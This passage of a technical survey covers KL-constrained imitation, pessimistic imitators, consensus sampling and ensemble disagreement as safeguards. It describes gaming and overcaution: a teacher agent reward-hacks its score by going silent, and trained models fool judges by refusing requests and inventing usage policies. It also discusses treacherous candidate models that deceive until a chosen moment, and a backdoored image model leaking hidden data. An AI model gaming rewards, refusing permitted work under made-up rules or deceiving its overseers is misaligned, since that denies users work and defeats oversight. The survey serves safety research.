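Switching to total variation distance would avoid the problem in the yes-or-no example, because it obeys the triangle inequality, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this measure fails even when the reference is a perfect copy of the mentor. If a policy maximizes its score within a cap on total variation distance, every action it takes more often than the reference does is one that maximizes the expected score.

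Moving a given amount of probability counts the same toward the cap wherever it goes. Suppose the reference chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, and never chooses C. The actions score 5, 6 and 100 respectively, with C scoring so highly because it exploits a flaw. With a cap of 0.1, the best policy moves ten percentage points from A to C, so it chooses C one time in ten, though the mentor never does. Any finite cap on KL divergence would have kept C at zero.

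The comparison is closer for an action that the reference takes very rarely. A total variation cap of 0.01 limits the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 1%, and a KL budget of about 0.08 nats gives the same protection. But the KL budget leaves the policy far more freedom elsewhere. It lets the policy raise the probability of one option in an even choice from 50% to about 70%, while the total variation cap allows only 51%.

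### A teacher that stopped talking

To test whether a real imitator has this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a chat with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy for the teacher's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

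They first tried the usual method of penalizing divergence per token at a fixed rate, but could not make it work. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. So they built a policy network that takes a KL budget for the whole episode as an input and cannot plan to exceed it. They raised the budget gradually during training, to a final 10 or 20 nats.

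With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Rewards were summed over the episode, so many silent exchanges could earn more than a few friendly ones. If a friendly exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, about six would fit into an episode and earn 5.4 in total, while silent exchanges of 8 tokens each would earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which left room for more exchanges.

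The agent used much of its budget on the first few replies. After several blank turns, Mixtral gave further blank turns a high probability, so staying silent used very little of the remaining budget. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change of spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of it to move toward that behavior and partly succeeded.

They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent got much less reward than the others, which they took as a sign of insufficient training. They then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy named, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

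| Judged to be | 20 nats against reference | 10 nats against reference | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

They also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, since more of the episode came after the switch. A developer who tracked only the average per token could wrongly conclude that the agents had become more like Mixtral.

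It is unclear whether Mixtral is more likely to be silent than its human sources. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the reference policy shows it at least once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with nothing, but this is a guess, because they had no mentor to measure against. Mixtral's training text may well contain blank forms and broken transcripts, so the probability it gives to silence could be partly accurate.

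The experiment also doesn't test one step of the theory. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies having short descriptions, because a short program can search for them. Silence was probably the best policy here, but it would be just as easy to describe if it earned no reward. The experiment does support the claims that an imitator gives simple, uncharacteristic behaviour enough probability for an optimizer to use, and that an optimizer will find it.

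### Related evidence since 2024

No independent replication seems to have appeared. The nearest recent evidence comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small language models to score answers as a much larger model would, then used these judges to train other models. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from their own judge rose, but their scores from the larger model eventually fell.

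When the judges did reason first, the trained models learned a trick that also fooled the larger model. They refused the request, made up a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter model using this trick beat a much stronger one in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Like silence, the trick has a short description and works for almost any prompt. However, Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default, because they had not seen it improve performance, so their results don't show how much divergence such a trick requires, or whether a firm limit on divergence would have prevented it.

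*ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilize language model training, reports that a policy can collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviours without a large penalty, provided the reference already contains them. The divergence in the opposite direction, from reference to policy, rose sharply because the policy had dropped other useful lines of reasoning. Engineers could use this reversed measure to detect a collapse like the teacher's silence, but not to determine whether the mentor would show the surviving behaviour.

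The penalty can still be useful. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of models that answer spatial reasoning questions, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a penalty weight as small as 0.0001 prevented the collapse. Models in the same study also left their reasoning section empty while still meeting the required format. When the developers added a reward for length, some outputs repeated the empty sections.

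In the conference version of their paper, published under the same title, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized to a purely predictive model. That was too broad by then, because *DAPO* had already dropped the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

### References that are too sure of themselves

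A neural imitator can also have the opposite fault. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements. The reference policy in such work is often a network, fitted to expert demonstrations, that outputs a mean action and a variance. The variance should increase in situations the expert never visited. In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, it instead shrank to nearly zero in those situations and kept shrinking as training continued.

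For a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a reference with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the divergence is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

If the means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the reference's standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the means stay the same, the divergence rises to about 2,500 nats. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training gradient also grows without limit as the reference's variance approaches zero. Learning then becomes slow and unstable, and the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference's prediction in the situations where that prediction is poor.

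Setting a minimum variance prevents the numerical explosion, but the policy still gets a poor training signal. The proposed remedy is to model the reference policy with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance increases with distance from its data. Policies trained with this reference clearly outperformed the leading methods of the time on several walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

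Both papers describe failures far from the demonstrations, but they propose opposite remedies. A wider variance gives the policy more freedom where the reference has little data. That freedom helps a simulated robot learn, but it is also what Cohen and colleagues' optimizer exploits. An overconfident reference is unsafe too, because it ties the policy tightly to an action that may be harmful. An imitator can avoid both problems by stopping when it is uncertain, as Cohen and colleagues' proposed pessimistic imitator does.

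### How far the argument reaches

The most obvious objection is that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and the proof depends on a mixture that includes every possible twin. A trained network holds no list of programs, and the robot references show that it can be far less open-minded than the theorem assumes. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an idealization of careful, open-minded reasoning, so if it fails, we should be wary of systems that come closer to it. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

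Even if networks do share that preference, they may not give the twins anything like the weight used in the proof. The theorem also needs an optimizer that can find near-optimal policies. The paper acknowledges that both its reference model and its training were too weak to validate the theorem directly.

The experiment is also small, with one reference model, one opening transcript, one sentiment classifier and six retained runs. A designer could easily fix the flaw in its reward by giving empty replies a score of zero, but engineers use a reference policy to guard against flaws they haven't noticed.

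In a thread also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the approach stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that reward generalizes further than behaviour, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues largely concede this, and aim only for decently superhuman performance that isn't catastrophic.

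Another suggestion in the thread was to check a policy at several scales, both token by token and through a high-level summary. If both checks use the same imitator, the summary can't reveal more divergence than the whole transcript, by the data-processing inequality. A separate model trained on summaries of real lessons might reveal more, since it could assign "the teacher never spoke" a probability far below 1 in 22,000.

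Open-mindedness can also make an agent safer. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) consider a Bayesian agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a reward of −L is possible. After any simple unprecedented event, the agent must assign some probability to programs in which that event leads to a reward of −L forever. If that probability is one in a million and L is above about 2 million, the agent's expected reward falls below −1, and a built-in rule transfers control to a mentor.

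Twins similar to those that weaken a KL constraint trigger a call for help here. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with a large enough L, the agent's own optimizing policy never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent more conservative. The agent also hands over control after harmless novelties. It is uncomputable, and nobody has yet tested an approximation.

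## Acting only where all plausible policies agree

An ordinary imitator has to choose an action even in situations that its mentor's record barely covers. A more careful imitator could keep every policy consistent with that record, act when they all choose the same action, and ask for help when they don't. Researchers first developed this rule for classification, where each input has one right answer.

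### Unanimous answers

Suppose a translation program has learned that "petit" means small and "chat noir" means black cat, but not whether "chat" or "noir" means cat. Two dictionaries fit these examples. Both translate "petit chat noir" as small, black and cat, so the program can give that answer whichever dictionary is right. For "petit chat", one gives "small cat" and the other "small black", so the program should answer "don't know".

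*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) applies this rule to learning how words map to units of meaning. The program answers only when all the candidate mappings that fit the data agree, so every answer is correct if the true mapping is among the candidates. No other rule could answer more inputs and keep that guarantee, because when the remaining candidates disagree, any of them could be the true one. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed the same idea for classifiers in 2010.

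Li, Littman and Walsh introduced the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework in 2008 to count how often a learner declines to answer. Suppose N candidate rules each give a definite answer, and the learner is told the right answer after every "don't know". Each right answer eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner declines at most N − 1 times.

A mentor's answers can eliminate candidate policies only if the mentor always does the same thing in the same situation. In CoinRun, one answer from such a mentor, at a level where the coin lay behind the character, would show which goal was intended. Real people vary, so a single action rarely rules out a candidate policy under which that action was unlikely but possible.

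### The pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) extends the rule to mentors whose behavior varies. Its imitator, like an ordinary Bayesian one, keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the mentor. It updates the weights only when the mentor acts, so its own actions don't count as evidence.

At each step, the agent ranks the candidate policies by weight. Its top set contains every policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all policies ranked above it. The agent's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

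Suppose an office assistant can reply to an email, forward it or delete it, and three candidate policies remain.

| | Weight | Reply | Forward | Delete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Policy B | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Policy C | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.815 | 0.148 | 0.037 | 1 |
| Minimum of A, B and C | | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
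| Minimum of A and B | | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Policies A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 10% of the total weight. With α = 0.05 all three count, and the agent asks for help 74% of the time and otherwise acts alone. With α = 0.2 policy C is excluded, and the agent asks only 9% of the time. Most of the extra requests at α = 0.05 come from C's preference for forwarding, which may be harmless. The method doesn't take harm into account, so harmless differences between policies trigger requests just as dangerous ones do.

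An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use the weighted average and delete the email 3.7% of the time, because B's 10% raises the average. The pessimistic imitator deletes it without asking 1% of the time with either value of α. Adding a candidate can raise an average but never a minimum. The problem with Bayesian imitators described earlier was that simple programs give probability to things the mentor would never do. The pessimistic imitator resists this problem because such programs can only make it ask more often.

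To test the method, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 3¹² candidates, about half a million. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match the client's probabilities.

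In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, an imitator with α = 10⁻¹⁴ asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Roughly 12,300 steps in each run required a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of them. After 1,000 steps of one run, the candidates in the top set assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one combination of features. The imitator used 0.11, although the most likely candidate assigned 0.22.

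### How far it can stray from the mentor

Earlier theorists of imitation mostly assumed that the environment restarts, so a learner's mistakes don't carry over. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow an environment that never resets and a mentor whose behaviour depends on the whole history. They assume that the mentor's true policy is one of the candidates, with some starting weight w.

The results depend on the true policy staying in the top set, which it does forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, because the inverse of its weight never rises in expectation. The same is true of a gambler's money in a fair game, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying that money by 100. If w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, the true policy's weight would have to fall by a factor of 100 before it could drop out, so the chance of it dropping out is also at most 1%.

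The next theorem limits how often the agent asks. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step and |A| the number of available actions. Then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the agent may never stop asking altogether. For example, if it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to about 2.6, and it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

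The bound is loose. For the travel agent, with equal starting weights, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The true sum can't have averaged more than about 487, because θ³ is never larger than θ and the sum of θ is the expected number of questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

While the true policy is in the top set, any action at a given step is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the mentor always acted. This is because the agent's own probability of taking the action is at most the mentor's, and when the agent asks, the mentor takes the action at its usual rate. If A is the true policy and α is 0.05, the agent deletes the email 1% of the time and the mentor deletes it another 0.74%, for a total of 1.74%.

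These factors multiply with each step. Over 1,000 steps, they can make a disaster at most 2.7 times as likely if the probability of asking never exceeds 0.1%, but up to about 21,000 times as likely if it can reach 1%. Anything the mentor would never do still has zero probability.

The same reasoning bounds the KL divergence from the mentor by the sum of the asking probabilities. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the divergence over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero. Their last theorem bounds the probability of any bad event using only its probability under the mentor. The bound goes to zero as that probability does, but so slowly that it is informative only for things a mentor would essentially never do. With three actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is above 1, and therefore useless, unless the event's probability under the mentor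 is below about e^(−900,000).

Both results also require the environment to respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. A client who responds differently to an email because a machine wrote it breaks this condition.

### Using the imitator as a reference policy

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using the pessimistic imitator, which only copies, as the reference policy for an agent that pursues a score. Cohen and colleagues prove that, while the true policy is in the top set, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the mentor. This is because the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the mentor.

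Suppose A is the true policy, and consider an optimizer whose policy is to delete every email. Its divergence from A is ln(1/0.01), about 4.6 nats. Its divergence from the weighted average is only 3.3 nats, so a budget of 4 nats would allow the deletions if the engineers used an ordinary Bayesian imitator. With the pessimistic imitator, the divergence is again 4.6 nats, so the same budget blocks the deletions.

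However, a policy that always acts may be unable to stay within the budget. If the imitator's probabilities add up to m, the closest policy that always acts still has a divergence of ln(1/m) per step. That is 1.35 nats for m = 0.26 and 0.094 for m = 0.91. Even at 0.094 nats per email, a lifetime budget of 20 nats would run out after about 212 emails. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act and, ideally, ask a person instead. Giving unfinished runs a score of zero would encourage the optimizer to act whenever the constraint permits.

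### Consensus sampling

The minimum has another weakness, which is that one eccentric candidate can stop the agent from acting. If C gave replying a probability of zero, the agent could never reply unaided while C was in the top set. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, tolerate some bad members. They start from k finished models, assume that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and choose a number of rounds R. Each round has three steps:

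1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a candidate output from it.
2. Compute the probability that every model gives to that output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns anything, the algorithm abstains. It only needs to sample from the models and compute the probability of an output, which it can do without access to their internals.

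For the three email policies with s = 2, the probability of replying averages 0.65 across all three and 0.525 across the two smallest values, so the algorithm accepts replying 81% of the time when it is sampled. It accepts forwarding 23% of the time and deletion 25%. A round accepts an action 60.5% of the time, so the algorithm abstains 39.5% of the time with one round and about 6% with three.

The risk bound follows from the acceptance rule and doesn't require anyone to define in advance which outputs are unsafe. In each round, the chance of drawing a given output is the average of the probabilities that the k models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability gives the chance that the round returns that output, which equals the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. This is no more than the average over any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. Summing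 over all unsafe outputs shows that one round's risk is at most the average risk of the s safest models, so the risk over R rounds is at most R times that average.

If deleting the email is the unsafe output, the two safest policies are A and C, each with a risk of 1%. Over three rounds, the risk is about 1.6%, below the upper bound of 3%. Choosing one of the three policies at random would delete the email 4% of the time.

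With s = 1 and a single round, consensus sampling returns each action with the lowest probability that any of the three policies gives it and abstains 74% of the time, as the pessimistic imitator does at α = 0.05. But the imitator asks less often as it learns from the mentor's answers, while consensus sampling doesn't learn and keeps abstaining at the same rate.

More rounds reduce abstention but weaken the bound on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method using the same models improves on this trade-off. The trade-off depends on how much the safe models overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability any safe model gives each output. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting that limit below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the risk bound is then 44 times the safe models' average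 risk.

Overlap also shrinks quickly as outputs get longer. Suppose one model answers yes with 60% probability at every yes-or-no choice, and another with 40%. They overlap by 80% on one choice, by less than 2% on a sequence of 200, and by less than one part in 700 million on a sequence of 1,000. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even benign language models may overlap very little. They expect the method to suit short or tightly specified answers better than long free-form ones.

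One test of consensus sampling used an open image model, Janus-Pro-7B, to generate pictures for 30 prompts. Two of the three sources produced ordinary pictures, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in pictures that looked normal. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 12%. It abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four.

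As Kalai and colleagues say, this was an easy test. The hostile source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and everything else zero, which made its outputs very easy to spot from the probabilities. The two ordinary sources overlapped perfectly because they were the same model, and separately developed models would not.

By the same theory, a hostile model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response. With four rounds, that is about 2.3 bits, so leaking the 67-bit encoded card number would take at least 29 responses. But the limit applies to each prompt separately, so a long conversation can leak information a little at a time. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, while some jailbreak prompts already work on many models.

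### Removing the option to abstain

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and that hostile models can make it less safe by giving safe outputs very low probabilities, which makes the algorithm more likely to accept an unsafe output relative to a safe one. The risk bound above still holds in that case. The paper's variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, keeps each rejected output and its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each, it adds up the n − s largest of the probabilities that the n models give it, and it returns the output with the largest sum.

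This guarantees an answer but adds a term to the risk bound. With Z as the chance that a round succeeds, and ρ as the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe, the bound becomes

R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ.

The paper treats the second term as negligible for large R, but its main safety statement requires R to be no larger than the number of models. With the three email policies and three rounds, (1 − Z)^R is about 6%, which is too large to ignore if the fallback is often unsafe.

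The fallback can also favour an outlier. If all three rejected outputs are "forward", it must return "forward", although only policy C prefers forwarding. If they are "forward", "forward" and "delete", it still returns "forward" because of C's 0.79. The fallback may make sense for a chatbot that has to say something or a vehicle that can't safely stop. If a mentor can step in, it is safer for the agent to abstain, as in the original algorithm.

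The paper also proposes that when an evaluator later judges an output unsafe, the system should find the model that gave that output the highest probability and stop using it for similar tasks. This requires an evaluator who can recognize the harm, whereas consensus sampling was designed to work without one.

### When the mentor is not on the list

Every guarantee for the pessimistic imitator depends on the true policy being one of the candidates, an assumption statisticians call realizability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this assumption often can't be met, since a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly. They think the imitator would plausibly still avoid bad events if the closest candidate did, but they haven't proved it.

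In the email example, if C is the true policy and α is 0.2, the agent replies unaided 85% of the time, though the mentor would reply only 20% of the time. It asks for help only 9% of the time, because A and B nearly agree. Leaving C off the list would have the same effect, and no value of α could then correct it.

Choosing α is also hard. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general method for estimating w. If the candidates are programs weighted by length, as in Solomonoff induction, w may be tiny. If α is kept in proportion to w, the bound on asking grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so each extra bit in the true policy's description multiplies the bound by 16.

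They suggest having the mentor take every action at first. If about half the weight belongs to candidates that confidently predict the wrong action, a single observation nearly doubles the true policy's share. That share grows much more slowly if the other candidates agree with the true policy almost everywhere and each makes its one mistake at a different time.

### Candidates that behave well until a chosen moment

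That slow case was central to the debate when Cohen announced the work on LessWrong in 2021, under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment concerns models that do well in training while pursuing a goal of their own. Such a candidate, which commenters called treacherous, could predict the mentor perfectly until a false prediction would best serve its goal. Cohen's answer is that the agent can't act on the false prediction alone while the true policy is in the top set. The disagreement makes the agent ask the mentor, whose reply counts against the treacherous candidate.

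One commenter described a case in which the agent has to ask for help at every decision. There are N candidates, one of them true, and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the false candidates choose the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, every candidate chooses the right action except one false candidate, a different one each time. The agent can't tell these decisions apart, because it always sees one candidate disagreeing with all the others. The number of questions is about 1/w, much like the KWIK bound. The commenter thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person.

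Cohen replied that real candidates would not fail one at a time. Most would mispredict the first paragraph they saw, so each early answer should remove at least half of the rivals' weight. At that rate, a true policy with a starting weight of 2^(−1,000) would need about 1,000 answers to overcome its disadvantage. Only treacherous candidates would then remain, and the number of further answers needed would depend on how much more weight they have than the true policy.

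Another commenter sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for a deterministic mentor who chooses between 0 and 1. It uses a lower limit δ on the true policy's starting weight and an upper limit ε on the combined weight of all treacherous candidates. The agent compares the total starting weight of the surviving candidates behind each option. It acts if all surviving candidates agree, or if one option leads by more than ε, since the treacherous candidates can't produce such a lead by themselves. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With δ at one in a million and ε at one in a thousand, that is around a thousand questions, compared with up to a million under strict unanimity.

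The first commenter agreed that this settled the number of questions for a mentor who never varies, and expected something like (ε/δ)² for one who does. The sketch also assumes that following harmless candidates is safe, which its author conceded is doubtful. Actions chosen by different harmless candidates can together form a dangerous sequence.

Everything then depends on ε/δ, and the commenters disagreed widely about its size. The first commenter thought it could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because in a model a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended version needed 100 more bits than a treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the intended version is simpler, because a treacherous one needs both a predictor of the mentor and a way to determine when to deviate.

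The commenter answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. A short treacherous candidate might therefore derive a detailed model of the mentor that would take many more bits to write out directly. Cohen acknowledged that if his view were right, choosing the simplest model would be enough. The pessimistic imitator is useful mainly in case he is wrong, and if he is very wrong, it could ask for help too often to be usable. Nobody in the thread had a way to measure the ratio.

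They also argued about timing. Treacherous candidates that deviate together can all lose weight after one answer, but if they take turns, each requires a separate question. Cohen argued that taking turns benefits the others but not the candidate that goes first, so candidates with different goals would have little reason to do it. One reader suggested that they might instead cooperate until the true policy left the top set, then all deviate together. Cohen replied that a small enough α makes that unlikely, as the fair-game argument shows. But a small α keeps more candidates in the top set, so the agent asks more questions.

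### Replacing the full list with an ensemble

One participant in the thread also objected that engineers train neural networks and do not perform exact Bayesian updating. Other participants replied that treacherous candidates are a problem even for a perfect Bayesian learner, so solving that case is progress. The objector accepted this but still thought most of the danger lies in the ways ordinary training departs from Bayesian updating.

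The exact method is certainly infeasible for large models. Restricting the candidates to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable in principle, but far too many candidates remain to weigh one by one. Cohen and colleagues call a tractable approximation an open question and know of no leading language model trained in a similar way.

An ensemble of trained networks is the obvious substitute for the top set. Cohen and colleagues say it may be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant mode of the posterior. A mode is a cluster of similar candidates with substantial weight. In the email example, policy C might stand for a mode with a tenth of the weight. If each training run drew a candidate at random according to the weights, ten networks would miss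 C about 35% of the time, and reducing that to 1% would take 44 networks. Real training runs aren't guaranteed to sample this way. Networks with the same data, architecture and training method might all resemble A or B, however many the engineers train.

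## Measuring disagreement among trained policies

Engineers can't weigh every program that might describe a mentor, so a feasible alternative is to train several networks and compare their actions. Training the same network twice usually gives two different policies, because each run starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. The simplest ensemble trains each member with a different random seed. Engineers can also train each member on a different part of the data, such as a separate set of game levels.

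Training ten members this way takes ten times as much compute as training one, which is too much for large models. Two alternatives need less compute: fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model, or making small random changes to the weights of a finished network and treating each altered copy as a member. But the members then have more in common, so they may agree where separately trained members would have disagreed.

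### Votes, variance and entropy

If the actions are discrete, each member can vote for one, and the share of votes for the most popular action measures agreement. A robot's actions are usually numbers, such as how far to move a gripper, so the variance among members can measure disagreement instead. Suppose one member's actions average −1 and another's average +1, each with a variance of 0.01. The total variance is 1.01, of which 0.01 comes from variation within each member and 1 comes from the difference between their averages.

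Probabilities allow a similar split using entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a).

It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for an even choice between two. If π̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, then

H(π̄) = average of H(πᵢ) + average of KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄).

The average of the KL divergences is the mutual information between the action and the member. It measures how much, on average, knowing which member will choose the next action tells someone about that action. Researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty, since members trained on enough data should converge on the same probabilities. With M members, it can't exceed ln M.

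Take two members and two actions, left and right, in three situations. In the last one, left is the wrong action.

| | Member 1, left/right | Member 2, left/right | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of different actions | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Both at even odds | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
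| Sure of the same wrong action | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When the members are sure of different actions, the mutual information is about 0.64 nats, close to the maximum for two members. When both members give the actions even odds, the total entropy is just as high, but the mutual information is zero because knowing which member is acting doesn't help predict the action. When both are sure of the same wrong action, every number in the row is low, so these measures don't detect the error.

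If each member votes by drawing an action at random from its own probabilities, uncertainty can look like disagreement. Two members' votes would differ 98% of the time when they are almost sure of different actions, but also 50% of the time when they agree that two actions are equally likely.

A single policy's entropy does not measure disagreement between policies. A member that is 99% sure has an entropy of 0.056 nats whether or not another member agrees with it. The mutual information is always zero in an ensemble of one.

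### Voting in video games

Two studies tested ensembles of policies on ProcGen, a set of 16 simple video games that includes CoinRun. Ghosh and colleagues' LEEP algorithm (2021) trains each member on its own share of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with the other members. When the members still disagree on a new level, the agent in effect picks one at random. This randomness can help an agent that might otherwise walk into the same wall forever because its policy gives a wrong action a high probability.

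*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random choice with deliberate exploration. Its agent, ExpGen, has ten members trained separately for reward and one policy trained to visit as many different situations as it can. At each step, each member draws an action. If enough of them choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploring policy takes over for a few steps. The number of steps is random because with a fixed number the agent could shuttle between two positions indefinitely.

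Exploration carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy's own score was 1.7% lower on new mazes, while the score of policies trained for reward was 38.8% lower. The table gives the average scores that Zisselman and colleagues report on unseen levels for some of the games.

| Game | Single policy | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
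| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

ExpGen beat a single policy in 13 of the 16 games, though often by a small margin, while LEEP did so in only three. These scores show that disagreement among ensemble members is a useful sign that an agent doesn't know what to do. They don't show that exploring is a cautious response, and Zisselman and colleagues note that in some domains a single wrong action could be disastrous.

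The new levels also had the same goal as the training levels. In this version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so ten members that had all learned to run right would agree and score well. The results don't show whether members disagree when the coin is somewhere else.

### When several actions are good

Most work on disagreement in 2025 and 2026 concerns robots that learn from human demonstrations. People often do the same task in different ways, which makes variance a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle at position 0. A competent policy that goes to −1 or +1 with equal probability has a variance of 1. A policy that hasn't learned the task might choose uniformly between −1 and +1, which includes driving into the obstacle. Its variance is only 1/3, so it looks less uncertain than the competent one.

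Entropy ranks the two policies correctly. If we divide the range into 20 bins, the competent policy uses two of them and has an entropy of about 0.7 nats, while the clueless one uses all 20 and has about 3 nats.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a score called action-chunk entropy. Robot policies now commonly generate a chunk of upcoming movements at once. The method samples a batch of chunks from one policy, sorts the movements planned for each future step into bins, computes the entropy of each step and adds up these entropies. The score still measures only the policy's own entropy, so it can't detect a mistake the policy makes confidently.

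They therefore paired it with a detector of unfamiliar camera images. The detector is a small network trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and it makes larger errors on images unlike those. The system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both scores have been high for several steps.

They tested FIPER on sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. To cause failures, they changed the sizes of the objects, the target positions, the rope's starting shape and the chair's starting position. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Across the five tasks, FIPER reached 78%, action-chunk entropy alone 74% and the best earlier method 69%. FIPER's alarms came on average 30% of the way through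 the time allowed.

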